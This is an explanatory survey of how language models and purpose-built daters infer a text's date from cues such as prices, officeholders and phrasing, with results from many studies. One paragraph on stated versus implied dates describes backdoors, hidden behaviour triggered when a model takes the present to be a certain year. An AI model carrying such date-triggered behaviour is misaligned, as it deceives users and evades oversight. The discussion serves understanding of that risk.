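# How accurately language models infer the present date from indirect textual cues

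## What a model would need to know to tell the date

A language model is a program that continues text, trained on an enormous collection of documents. It has no clock, so unless a developer puts today's date into the text it receives, it has to infer the date from indirect evidence, such as a price, a gadget, the name of a president or a turn of phrase. Historians date undated letters from the same sort of evidence. Researchers in language processing call the task document dating, which means using only a text to estimate when it was written.

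Suppose an assistant receives this message and nothing else:

> My grandmother wants to mail a letter to President Trump. Stamps are 49 cents and I have one left. Is that enough for four pages, or should I take a picture with my iPhone and email it, lol

A careful reader with an almanac can place this text within a single year. The iPhone rules out any date before 2007, when Apple released it. The president and the price of the stamp provide most of the remaining evidence. The "lol" helps very little, since people have typed it for decades.

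### Cues and the bounds they give

A mention of a technology limits how early a text could have been written, but not how late. Nobody mentioned an iPhone in 1995, but people will keep mentioning iPhones for as long as they remember them.

A text that names the current holder of an office narrows the date to that person's time in office. The Architect of the Capitol, the office that prepares the US Capitol for presidential inaugurations, lists the date of every inauguration. Since the 1930s, an elected president's term has begun at noon on January 20 of the year after the election. Donald Trump's name gives two possible intervals, because he was president from January 2017 to January 2021 and has been again since January 2025.

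A price usually narrows the date more than an officeholder's name does, though this depends on the decade. The US Postal Service's *Rates for Domestic Letters Since 1863* shows postage changing every year or two in recent times. But the rate for a one-ounce letter stayed at 2 cents from 1885 to 1917 and at 3 cents from 1932 to 1958, so a mention of a 3-cent stamp in a letter from the second period narrows the date much less than the president's name would.

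Phrasing can make some dates more likely than others, but it doesn't set a firm earliest or latest date. If an expression is twice as common in texts from 2017 as in texts from 2014, finding it in a text doubles the odds that the text is from 2017 rather than 2014.

Bayes' rule puts all four kinds of cue on one footing. Write *x* for the text and *t* for the date of writing:

P(t | x) ∝ P(x | t) × P(t)

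The probability of a date, given the text, is proportional to how likely such a text would be at that date, times how likely the date seemed before anyone read the text. If the cues are roughly independent of each other once the date is fixed, their likelihoods multiply. A hard cue has a likelihood of zero outside its interval, so multiplying two hard cues amounts to intersecting their intervals. For the message about the stamp, the official dates give this:

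| Evidence | Dates it allows |
|---|---|
| iPhone | 2007 onward |
| One-ounce stamp at 49 cents | January 26, 2014 to April 9, 2016; January 22, 2017 to January 20, 2018 |
| Trump in office | January 20, 2017 to January 20, 2021; January 20, 2025 onward |
| All of them together | January 22, 2017 to January 20, 2018 |

The price and the president each leave two separate stretches open, and only one stretch is common to both. It lasts 364 days. (The 49-cent price has two stretches because the Postal Service cut it to 47 cents in April 2016 and restored it nine months later. Had the writer complained that stamps were "back up to 49 cents", the price alone would have been enough.)

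A second cue can narrow the date considerably or not at all. A 25-cent stamp points to the period from April 1988 to February 1991, and a mention of Ronald Reagan as the current president cuts those 34 months to less than ten. A 78-cent stamp points to the year that began on July 13, 2025. That whole year falls within Trump's second term, so a mention of him as the current president doesn't narrow the date further.

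The zeros in this calculation are too strict for real messages. Americans call former presidents "President" out of courtesy, so a grandmother could have written to President Trump in 2022. People misremember prices or quote last year's. A text may also be about a time other than its own, as when a memoir written in 2026 mentions the 49-cent stamps of 2014. For this reason, *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how programs answer questions about time, lists document dating separately from estimating a text's focus time, the period the text is about. A sensible reader replaces each zero with a small number, so that several weak cues can outweigh one strong cue that looks wrong.

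### Three questions

A test of whether a model "knows the date" may be putting any of three questions to it:

- When did the author write this text?
- What year does the model assume it is now?
- Does this text come from after the end of the model's training?

A good answer to one of these questions is poor evidence that a model can answer the others. For example, a model might correctly date the stamp message to 2017. If somebody is sorting the old mailbox that contains it in October 2026, the model needs to track both the message's date and the present date, and getting the first right doesn't show what it assumes about the second. Piryani and colleagues give a related case, a document from August 4, 2015, whose author writes "today" and "next week". A reader who interprets those words relative to the date of reading gets the events wrong by years.

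The present cannot be earlier than the date when the newest text in the context was written. In a live chat, that text is normally the user's last message, sent seconds ago, so dating the message is nearly the same as dating the present. With a pasted report or an old email thread, the gap between the writing date and the present can be any length. A model has to judge which situation it is in before it can use the date it has inferred.

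A model can assume the correct date without inferring it. A model that answers "2026" to every question about the current year will be right until the end of 2026, whatever the context contains. A model may also hold more than one assumption about the current year. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that different interventions affect the year implied by a model's choice of verb tense and the year it gives when asked.

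Whether a text was written after training ended is a yes-or-no question, and a model can answer it well while dating texts poorly, or the reverse. A model might date newspaper articles from 1990 to 2020 to within a year on average, but that would not help it tell whether an article was written two months before or two months after its training ended, because its typical error is larger than the distance to the boundary. Another model might detect that a text contains something it has never met but be unable to tell whether the text is three months or three years too new. Unfamiliar content also doesn't show that a text is recent, since a private letter from 1974 or a novel can be full of names that appear nowhere in the training data.

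### Training, cutoffs and release

A model's training data can end at more than one date, because developers build the model in two phases and the data for each phase have their own dates. In pre-training, they adjust the model to predict the next word across a vast body of web pages, books and reference works. OLMo 2, an open model family from the research institute Ai2, was pre-trained in two stages, first on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller, higher-quality selection. In post-training, developers use much smaller sets of example instructions, answers and human preferences to turn this base model into an assistant. Van Adrichem and colleagues traced the year implied by a model's use of tense to pre-training and the year it gives on request to post-training.

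The training cutoff is the date of the latest material in a model's training data, as declared by the developer or estimated by outsiders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the cutoff as January 2026 on its page for *Claude Fable 5* and as June 2026 on its page for *Claude Fable 5.1*. A newer version does not necessarily have newer data. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, also from Anthropic, lists the same January 2026 cutoff for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

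The effective cutoff is the date up to which a model's knowledge of a particular subject is in fact reliable. The notion comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, who offer the example of someone seeking tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 whose knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022. They defined the effective cutoff for a resource such as Wikipedia as the date of the version that the model matches best, and they found that it often falls well before the declared one. Their explanation has two parts:

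- A new crawl of the web contains a great many old pages. A crawl from 2023 can hold copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016.
- Developers try to remove duplicates from the data, but their tools miss copies that differ in small ways, such as the numbering of citations. Old versions have had more time to spread, so more of them survive.

Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajama model's training data predated 2023, although its developers had deliberately included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. The model best matched Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues caution that the point of best match is not always sharp and that an effective cutoff should be read as a range of dates. A model's knowledge therefore fades out over a period that differs by subject. Cheng and colleagues could check their explanation because the training data were public. Nobody outside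 the company can do this for a closed model, as Marc Marone, one of the paper's authors, acknowledges in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025).

The release date is the day the public can first use the model. If anyone can download the model's parameters, its training cutoff cannot be later than this date, since the downloaded file cannot contain later text. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating the end of a model's training data, treats the release date as less reliable for models available only through a company's servers, because outsiders cannot see whether the company has since changed the model.

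### Beyond the training period

A model can date a text from within its training period by comparing it with the text it was trained on from each year. A message that mentions a 49-cent stamp and President Trump, for example, resembles text from 2017 more than text from 2014 or 2020. In terms of Bayes' rule, training supplies an estimate of P(x | t), the probability of text *x* given date *t*, for every *t* up to the cutoff.

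It supplies no such estimate for any later date, and customers always use a deployed model at a later date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, more than four months after the model's training data ended, and has said that it will not retire the model before June 9, 2027. Some messages will therefore reach the model more than sixteen months after its data ended. For Fable 5.1 the gap at release was only about two months, but its training data also cover none of the period in which customers use it.

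Stamp prices illustrate how a model might extrapolate the date. USPS raised the price of a stamp from 73 to 78 cents on July 13, 2025, well inside Fable 5's training period. *U.S. Postal Service Recommends New Prices for July* (2026) announced a further rise to 82 cents on April 9, 2026, after the model's cutoff. The regulator approved the increase on May 27, to take effect on July 12 (Merrill, 2026). If a user mentions an 82-cent stamp, the price matches no period in Fable 5's data. Stamp prices nearly always rise, so the model could fairly infer that the date is later than any in its data, and since the last increase came in July, it might guess the summer of 2026. But the figure could also be a typing error, a fictional detail, or a price from 2027.

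Fable 5.1 is better placed, because its training data run to June 2026 and may well include the announcement and the approval, which would give it the date the 82-cent price began. No one yet knows when that price will end. The 49-cent intervals have firm end dates only because the table also records the prices that followed them. A cue that would date an old text to within a year therefore gives only the earliest possible date for a text written now.

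Some cues, unlike changes in phrasing, follow a schedule that a model can project past its training cutoff. The Constitution sets the day each presidential term begins, so a model trained on data up to 2026 can work out that Trump's term is due to end at noon on January 20, 2029. A president can also take office off schedule, as Lyndon Johnson did on November 22, 1963.

A recent text is harder to date when it mentions nothing new. Suppose a user in October 2026 mentions an iPhone and President Trump but no price. Every day since January 20, 2025 fits. Fable 5's training data contain plenty of text from 2025 and none from October 2026, so a model that only picks the best match will choose 2025. Such errors would probably lean toward the past. To correct for them, the model has to use information that is not in the message. People are using the model, which they can do only after its release,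 so the present is some months or years later than the latest period it recognizes.

### Stated and implied dates

A model needs this knowledge only when the context doesn't state the date. A stated date might appear, for example, in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. An implied date is one that a reader can only infer from the content or wording. Piryani and colleagues distinguish questions in the same way. "What happened in 1947?" names its year, whereas "Who was Prime Minister of the UK when the Berlin Wall fell?" requires the reader to know that the Wall fell in 1989. They judge that current systems handle implicit cues poorly and depend too much on explicit dates.

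The difference between a stated date and an implied one matters for the security problem of backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone has trained into a model and that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a secret phrase or a date, and van Adrichem and colleagues mention the risk that an adversary could set off a backdoor by manipulating what the model takes to be the current year. If the trigger is a stated date, the model only has to recognize a few characters in its context. If it is an implied date, the model must either infer when the context comes from and take that as the present, or recognize that the context is newer than its training data. A mistake in doing so either sets the behavior off too early or leaves it dormant.

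## Programs trained to date documents from their wording

How often a model makes such mistakes depends partly on how much a text's wording reveals about its date. Researchers have measured this by building daters, programs that only date texts. They train a dater on texts with known dates, then test it on other texts with the dates withheld. Vashishth, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019), in *Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks*, credit the first automatic method to Franciska de Jong and two co-authors, who published it in 2005.

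### From word counts to a date

The simplest daters need nothing but word counts. Kumar, Lease and colleagues (2012), in *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, describe a version that works like this:

1. Divide the timeline into periods of equal length, such as decades.
2. Join all the training texts from each period into one long text and count how often every word occurs in it.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities, mixing in a little of each word's frequency across all periods.
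4. Compute how probable the words of a new text are under each period's distribution.
5. Return the midpoint of the best-scoring period, or the probabilities of all the periods.

Step 4 applies Bayes' rule, with periods in place of exact dates. For a text *x* made up of words *w*, and a period *t*:

P(t | x) ∝ P(t) × ∏ P(w | t)

The product runs over every word in the text, so a word that occurs twice counts twice. Kumar and colleagues set P(t) according to how many training texts fell in each period. The mixing in step 3 is known as smoothing:

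P(w | t) = λ × (frequency of w in period t) + (1 − λ) × (frequency of w in all periods)

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and the developers choose it by trial. As with the stamp message, small numbers replace zeros, so one missing word can't rule out a whole period.

Suppose a dater has 10,000 words of training text from each of three decades, λ is 0.9, and the decades are equally likely to begin with. A new text contains "wireless" once, "telegram" once, and nothing else that the program counts. All the counts here are invented:

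| | 1920s | 1960s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wireless" per 10,000 words | 20 | 2 | 30 |
| "telegram" per 10,000 words | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| "wireless" after smoothing | 19.7 | 3.5 | 28.7 |
| "telegram" after smoothing | 28.3 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Product of the smoothed values | 559 | 37 | 38 |
| Probability of the decade | 88% | 6% | 6% |

"Wireless" alone would favor the 2000s, but "telegram" outweighs it. The program can answer "1925", the midpoint of the most probable decade, or report all three probabilities. Without smoothing, the 2000s would have had a probability of zero, although many people wrote about telegrams in 2005.

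The formula treats words as independent, which they aren't. A text that mentions a telegram once is likely to mention it again, but the formula counts each mention as new evidence. Over several hundred words, the program therefore tends to assign one period a higher probability than its accuracy justifies.

Some daters compare whole distributions instead. They measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the word frequencies of the text and those of each period:

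D(x ‖ t) = Σ P(w | x) × log( P(w | x) / P(w | t) )

The sum runs over the distinct words in the text. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the text often uses words that were rare in the period. The method chooses the period with the smallest divergence. When all periods are equally likely beforehand, divergence ranks them in the same order as likelihood. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the best versions of the two methods had identical errors.

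### Daters from 2012 to 2019

Kumar and colleagues tested how well a program could date text from implicit cues alone. They used a tool to find time expressions and deleted these, along with all numbers and the most common words. They trained the dating program on 224,476 Wikipedia biographies of people who lived between 3800 BC and 2010, assigning each biography to every period that overlapped with the person's life. The program then estimated the midpoint of a person's life from a biography it had not seen.

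They report a median error of 22 years and a mean error of 36 years, which match the results on the texts they used to tune the program's settings. On the separate test texts, the median was 22.5 years and the mean 37.4. A program that always answered 1915, the year covered by the most biographies, had a median error of 38.5 years and a mean of 81.1. The trained program's mean error is well above its median because it got a minority of people badly wrong.

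They also tried a rule that used only the stated dates. It returned the midpoint of the first two dates in the original biography. Its median error was zero, since more than half of the biographies open with the dates of birth and death, but its mean error was 307 years because it fails completely on the others.

Wikipedia's contributors wrote all of these biographies in the years before September 2010, when Kumar and colleagues obtained their copy of the site. The dater was therefore estimating what Piryani and colleagues call the focus time of a text, meaning the period it is about, and it relied heavily on names. Rare surnames were among the most informative words, along with terms such as "wavelength" and "teleplay", while words like "goodness" and "lantern" were nearly useless.

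A test on short stories comes closer to actual document dating. Kumar and colleagues used a program still trained only on biographies to date 345 Project Gutenberg stories published between 1798 and 2008. The median error was 19 years and the mean 22.9, compared with a mean of 37 for always guessing near the middle of the range. Fiction rarely names historical figures, so most of that improvement must come from ordinary vocabulary.

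The dater's worst mistakes show the limits of counting words. It placed a group of Wikipedia pages, each listing the events of a year between 150 and 250 AD, in the second century BC. The pages were short and full of words like "Roman", "Greek", "Han" and "dynasty". Those words also occur in biographies of people from the right centuries, but they are more common in biographies from the earlier period.

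By the end of the decade, researchers had moved from word counts to neural networks and from biographies to news. Vashishth and colleagues built NeuralDater and tested it on about 675,000 Associated Press articles from 1995 to 2010 and 647,000 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 1996. They measured accuracy as the share of articles whose publication year the program predicted correctly. Random guessing would be about 6% accurate for the AP articles and 10% for the *Times*.

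NeuralDater analyzes the grammar of each sentence and builds a graph of the events and times that an article mentions. If an article refers to 1995 and then to something that happened "four years after", the program can use the graph to calculate 1999. Older programs tended to choose 1995 or a year next to it. *AD3* (Ray, Dasgupta and Talukdar, 2019) improved on NeuralDater by using attention, which lets a network learn to give some words more weight than others. It trains one network on the wording and another on the order of events, then averages their probabilities with nearly equal weight.

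| Program | Accuracy, AP | Accuracy, *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| BurstySimDater (words that surge in certain periods) | 45.9% | 38.5% |
| MaxEnt-Joint (hand-built features for times and names) | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| General-purpose convolutional network | 56.3% | 50.4% |
| MaxEnt-Uni-Time (single words and time expressions) | 57.5% | 50.5% |
| NeuralDater | 64.1% | 58.9% |
| AD3 | 68.2% | 62.2% |

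NeuralDater beat the strongest older method in Vashishth and colleagues' comparison by 6.6 percentage points on the AP articles and 8.4 on the *Times*. The 19-point improvement they highlight is over BurstySimDater, a weaker method.

None of these accuracies measures dating from implicit cues alone, because the articles still contained explicit dates. NeuralDater did worse on articles that mentioned no year. AD3's wording network did better on longer articles, and its event network did better on articles with more events and times to connect.

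Splitting the articles at random probably helped too. The researchers assigned 80% of them to training, so the AP training set held around 650 articles from an average week. News outlets often cover the same event several times within a week, so a test article about a plane crash would often have had others about the same crash in the training data. A language model in use has no comparable training data from the week in which someone is talking to it.

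### Daters as judges of style

More recent dating programs start from networks pretrained on unlabeled text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) further trained one such network, RoBERTa, to predict publication dates, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. They used it to test whether GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, sounded right for the period when it continued passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They chose a program for this because people, they note, are not especially good at dating short passages precisely.

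They didn't measure how well people date passages, so the remark rests on their experience as scholars of the period. A related experiment of theirs gives it some support. Three experts read answers written by language models and judged whether each could plausibly have come from 1914. The experts agreed 79.4% of the time, which is only moderate agreement because "plausible" was the more common verdict and they would often have agreed by chance. All of them found the task difficult and often had to look things up before deciding.

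The RoBERTa model's date estimates for genuine passages varied widely but peaked in the early twentieth century. Its estimates for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first, even though the prompt included the year and up to twenty examples of period prose. Underwood and colleagues then trained the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand passages from the period, and the estimated dates of its continuations became almost indistinguishable from those of genuine text.

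Human readers were harder to fool. Asked to pick the genuine answer from four answers to the same question, they chose correctly 56% of the time and chose the answer from a specially trained GPT-4o-mini 30% of the time. Underwood and colleagues suspect that their judge relies on coarse stylistic evidence. If so, a program can date texts accurately and still overlook a mention of something nobody knew in 1914.

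In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a newer dating program for a benchmark of how well language models can write like people from the years 1831 to 1930. They illustrate the kind of clue it might use with two sentences about blood circulation. One, from an 1888 medical textbook, reads "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke". The other, written by a present-day language model, refers to "the primary driver of blood flow". Every word in both existed in 1888, but "real cause" was much more common in the nineteenth century than it is now, and "primary driver" was rare before 1960.

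The *Chronologic* dater is a version of DeBERTa, another pretrained network. It divides the years from 1680 to 2040 into 36 ten-year bins and assigns a probability to each. The training corpus supplied 66,000 passages, 2,000 from each decade from the 1700s to the 2020s, and no author appears in both the training and the test passages. The training target is a bell curve centered on the true year, with a standard deviation of 15 years, so training penalizes a miss by one bin far less than a miss by ten.

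Accuracy would be a poor measure for such a program, since it ignores both the size of a miss and the program's confidence. Underwood and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write F(z) for the total probability that the dater gives to all dates up to *z*, and *y* for the true date:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The term 1[z ≥ y] is 0 before the true date and 1 from then on, which is what F would look like if the dater were certain and correct. The score measures how far the actual F departs from that ideal. It comes out in years, and lower is better. For a passage from 1880:

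| Forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Certain of 1880 | 0 years |
| Half on 1880, half on 1900 | 5 years |
| Even spread over the century centered on 1880 | about 8 years |
| Certain of 1890 | 10 years |
| Certain of 1900 | 20 years |

If a program puts all its probability on one year, its score is the number of years by which it is wrong. A program that spreads its probability over several years scores better than one that is certain and wrong, but worse than one that is certain and right.

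On new passages from 1831 to 1930, the *Chronologic* dater's error was 16.7 years for a single passage. A forecaster who knew only that a passage came from those hundred years, and spread the probability evenly across them, would also have an average error of 16.7 years on passages from throughout the century. The dater isn't told the century, and an even spread over all 36 bins would have an average error of about 34 years, so it has clearly learned something about dating text. But one short passage gives it only about as much information as being told the century would.

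The passages are short, sometimes a single sentence and never more than 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and longer ones allow more precise dates. Underwood and colleagues compare each answer with genuine passages of similar length and date. Individual estimates are noisy, so they then average the results over the whole benchmark. GPT-4o's answers came out 79 years too modern on average, compared with only 4 years for GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model. Someone trying to date a single message from a user can't average this way.

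Recognizing a period style is easier than producing it, so general models may be sensitive to style even though GPT-4o failed to sound like 1914. Underwood and colleagues took questions from *Chronologic* on which reasoning models had scored badly and offered each model a choice between its own bad answer and the genuine one. The models chose the genuine one 71% to 84% of the time, but the test didn't ask them for a date. Daters succeed after training on thousands of texts labeled with their dates, which establishes that the evidence is in the wording. A general model has read plenty of similar wording, but that doesn't establish that it uses the evidence to work out a date.

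### Function words at one conference

Topics change along with style, so a program that seems to recognize the phrasing of 2025 may only be recognizing that year's topics. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, separated the two better than most studies. They analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from all the proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction, between 1982 and 2026.

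One test used only 157 function words, such as "of", "this" and "while", which give sentences their grammatical structure but reveal almost nothing about a paper's subject. A logistic regression added up the weighted frequencies of these words to give each paper a score, which was used to classify the paper as from 2021–2023 or 2024–2026.

The reported result is an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen later paper gets a higher score than a randomly chosen earlier one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

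| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Function words, split at 2024 | 0.864 |
| The 300 most frequent content words, split at 2024 | 0.857 |
| Function words, placebo split at 2014 | 0.581 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.498 |

For the placebo, Kosch and colleagues ran the same procedure on papers from 2011 to 2016, divided at 2014, when nothing in particular had happened. A high AUC here would have meant that the method found a difference wherever the papers were divided. The more surprising result is that function words carried about as much information about the period as content words did.

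An AUC of 0.864 is of limited use for sorting individual papers. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between them would recognize about 78% of the later papers and mistake about 22% of the earlier papers for later ones. A stricter cutoff that misclassifies only 1% of the earlier papers would recognize about 22% of the later ones. For the placebo split, the same assumption and 1% limit give about 2%.

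The years around 2024 are also a special case because AI writing tools spread quickly across the field, and people who use the same few tools can end up with similar phrasing. Authors submitted their CHI 2024 papers in September 2023, and Kosch and colleagues treat these papers as the first that could have drawn on widely available tools. In the later papers, "across" and "beyond" became more frequent, while "of", "a" and "is" became less so. They read this as compression, as when "adaptation of the user interface" becomes "user interface adaptation".

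AI tools can't account for the whole change, because words in CHI papers began getting longer around 2021 or 2022, before authors could have used the tools. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI accelerated a shift already under way. The conference also grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in many new authors, and its subject matter moved heavily toward AI. Measuring function words controls well for the change in topic but poorly for the change in authors.

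The placebo is probably the better guide to ordinary times. Over six years without an upheaval, function words separated the earlier papers from the later ones only slightly better than chance, though this is a single split at a single conference. A comparison of whole function-word profiles is consistent with this result. Most year-to-year changes since 2021 were among the smallest in the conference's history, but the change from 2016 to 2026 was the largest over any ten years. Because phrasing drifts slowly, it might place a paper in the right part of a decade but would seldom identify the year.

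Fashions in wording can also reverse. In CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 occurrences per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. The word's presence therefore favors 2024 over 2022 by about nine to one, but it can't distinguish 2022 from 2026. A program trained on texts up to 2024 would associate "delve" with the newest writing, and might date a 2026 paper too early because the word is missing.

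### Texts newer than the training data

More generally, all of these daters must choose from a fixed list of periods, and the probabilities they assign must add up to one across that list. NeuralDater's list for AP articles ends in 2010, so it would have to date an article from 2026 to a year between 1995 and 2010, with no indication that the right year was unavailable. Vashishth and colleagues acknowledge that the program does badly on articles about events outside the years it was trained on.

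The *Chronologic* dater has bins up to 2040, but its training texts stop around 2020. Underwood and colleagues added the extra bins so that the bell curves for the latest texts would not be cut off. The dater has therefore learned to put some probability on the 2030s when a text looks very recent.

Programs that date texts by counting words also handle new vocabulary poorly. A word that appears in none of the training texts gives every period a probability of zero, so the program can't choose between them. Smoothing with the word's overall frequency doesn't help, because that is zero too. Programs usually skip unknown words instead. This rarely matters for texts from the training years, where unknown words are mostly typing errors or obscure names, but in newer texts it discards the names of new products and events, which are often the best evidence that a text is new.

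## General language models asked to date texts and events

Researchers can ask a general language model for a date without giving it special training. They call this a zero-shot test because the model gets a question and no worked examples. The model can answer with any year, whereas a dater must choose from a fixed list of periods. But a correct answer is harder to interpret. A model that dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813 may have remembered the publication date rather than worked it out from Jane Austen's vocabulary.

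### Books the models already knew

In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to train small models on the English of particular periods, so they needed the original dates of the books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They gave three general models each book's title and author, but none of its text, and asked for the year. To check the answers, they dated 1,054 works by hand.

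| Model | Within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 84% |

The comparison favors GPT-4o. Fittschen and colleagues noticed that some of their own dates were doubtful, so they researched a second date for the works GPT-4o had misdated and accepted either date as correct. They did not do this for the works that only the other two models had misdated.

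They also give scores that exclude answers more than 50 years off, but two of GPT-4o's scores cannot both be right: within one year for 96% of the works and within ten years for only 94%. Llama's scores are consistent with each other and imply that about 9% of its answers were more than 50 years off, even though it had the author's name.

The test measures how well models recall literary history. Fittschen and colleagues say it isn't clear that their method would work on less well-documented texts, and a private letter usually has no publication history to recall. A test of inference would hide the title and author and use texts that cannot have been in the model's training data. It would also report the typical error in years, so that readers could compare it with the *Chronologic* dater's 16.7 years.

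### Events by year, month and day

Texts often mention events, and a model that knows when those events happened can infer the earliest date an unfamiliar text could have been written. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know when events happened, using short descriptions of major events between 1750 and 2023. They took the descriptions from Wikipedia's pages about individual years, removed any that contained a year, and asked six models for the date, with 3,000 events for each level of date precision.

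| Model | Correct day | Correct month | Correct year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 13.0% | 17.9% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 24.6% | 22.2% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 32.9% | 49.9% | 70.5% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 36.0% | 30.9% | 75.4% |
| Command R+ | 38.7% | 47.2% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4 | 56.3% | 56.3% | 77.0% |

GPT-4 lost 27% of its accuracy going from years to days and Llama lost 75%, with the other models in between. The month scores in the middle column are less trustworthy, because Qwen and Jamba scored higher on days than on months, although a full date can hardly be right if its month is wrong. The models often didn't use the requested date format, so Wallat and colleagues had to write their own program to match the answers, which may have caused some of the oddities.

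Most of the years Llama gave were fairly close to the correct ones, but one was more than 300 years off. Its wrong answers tended to be too recent.

Herel, Bartek and Mikolov (2024), in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, used sentence probabilities rather than questions to test whether models could match events to months. They collected 1,150 events from 2022 and 2023, such as Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google in May 2023. For each event they wrote 24 sentences that differed only in the month, each with an opening like "It is May 2023 and" followed by the event. They computed the model's probability for each whole sentence and took the month in the most probable one as its answer. By Bayes' rule, this is the model's most probable month given the event, with the probability of the sentence's opening as the prior.

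The best model, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, chose the correct month for 39.7% of the events and had it among its top five for 75.4%. The weakest, Microsoft's small Phi-2, was correct for 4.7%, while random guessing would be correct for 4.2%. Rewording the sentence that described an event often changed the answer. When the best model was right about the original sentence, it was right about only 66% of the paraphrases.

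Wallat and colleagues also described two events to each model and asked whether the first had happened before the second. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4's accuracy depended on how far apart the events were:

| Gap between the events | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same year | 53.5% |
| 1 year | 56.9% |
| 5 years | 64.0% |
| 10 years | 70.1% |
| 30 years | 79.4% |
| 100 years | 86.6% |

These scores are lower than GPT-4's accuracy in dating single events would allow. It gives the correct year for 77% of events, so if its errors are independent, it can date both events correctly in about 59% of pairs. If it compared the years in those pairs and guessed in the others, it would be right about 80% of the time for any two events from different years. GPT-4 reached that level only when the events were about 30 years apart. It evidently didn't compare the years, and a model that first wrote down both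 dates might do much better.

The other models' ordering scores are harder to believe. Qwen scores exactly 81.1% at gaps of 1, 10 and 100 years but 57.5% at 5 years. Gemma and Jamba each also repeat one score at the same three gaps. A model with any plausible grasp of chronology would not produce this pattern, so GPT-4's steady rise is better evidence.

All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. Accuracy mostly rose with size, so today's much stronger models would probably score higher. They may well still identify the year of an event more accurately than the day, because training texts mention the year far more often.

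### Working back from a fact to its date

Most questions about history go from a date to a fact, such as which prize somebody won in 2008, but dating a text requires going from facts to a date. Wallat and colleagues tested models in both directions on facts from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. When the questions were reversed, each model failed between 47% and 68% of those it had answered correctly in the usual direction. GPT-4 answered 31.4% of the original questions correctly, but only 16.5% correctly in both directions.

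Some of this drop may come from the form of the answer. "Who was president in 2005?" has a one-word answer, while "When was Bush president?" requires a start and end date. But a model can clearly store a fact in a way that hardly helps it date a text mentioning that fact.

Bayes' rule can be used to date a text from its probability given each possible date. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) measured essentially this probability. Its dataset, TimeStress, contains 2,003 well-known facts that held for more than three years and had ended by 2021. For each fact, the study compared the probability a model assigned to the answer when the question included a correct date and when it included a wrong one. For example, a model passes if it assigns "Barack Obama" a higher probability as president of the USA in 2011 than in 1998. The ratio of the two probabilities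 is also the weight that a mention of President Obama should carry when deciding between those dates.

Khodja and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best preferred the correct date in 72% to 83% of comparisons. That is well above chance, but many of the wrong dates were easy to rule out, such as one that placed Samarkand in the Soviet Union in 1789.

Khodja and colleagues stress a much lower figure, the share of facts on which a model is robust, meaning that it wins every comparison for that fact. The best model was robust on 6% of facts in an early version of the paper and 11% in the published version. This standard is severe because a fact has on average 11 correct dates and 74 wrong ones, spread over three levels of precision, which allows some 270 comparisons. A model that won each comparison independently with 99% probability would be robust on only about 7% of facts. The win rate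 is more useful for judging a single dating decision.

The size of the errors is more worrying than their frequency. Khodja and colleagues looked at facts for which a model preferred the correct date in at least 95% of comparisons. They measured how far the wrong dates it still preferred were from the middle of the true period, in multiples of the period's length. In 9% of cases the distance was at least three lengths, which for an eight-year presidency means 24 years or more. When a text contains only one cue, the model has no other cue to correct such an error.

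Changing the level of precision also led to errors. In 38% of cases where a model was always right about a fact at one level, such as years, it made mistakes at another, such as exact days.

The studies found different effects from post-training. Khodja and colleagues found that assistants generally did better than their base models, but Herel and colleagues found that every assistant they tested did worse, with Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters falling from 31.0% to 17.6%. Both groups scored probabilities on plain text, so prompt format doesn't explain the difference.

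### Which figures were public on a given day

In *Total Recall?*, Federal Reserve economists Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested much finer timing. They wanted to know whether a model could act as a forecaster in the past, which requires knowing which statistics had already been published. They told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assume that it was 5 p.m. on a particular day and asked for the latest month covered by published figures. They asked this ten times for each of 13 monthly series, including consumer prices and unemployment, for each day of a 60-week period starting on January 1, 2014.

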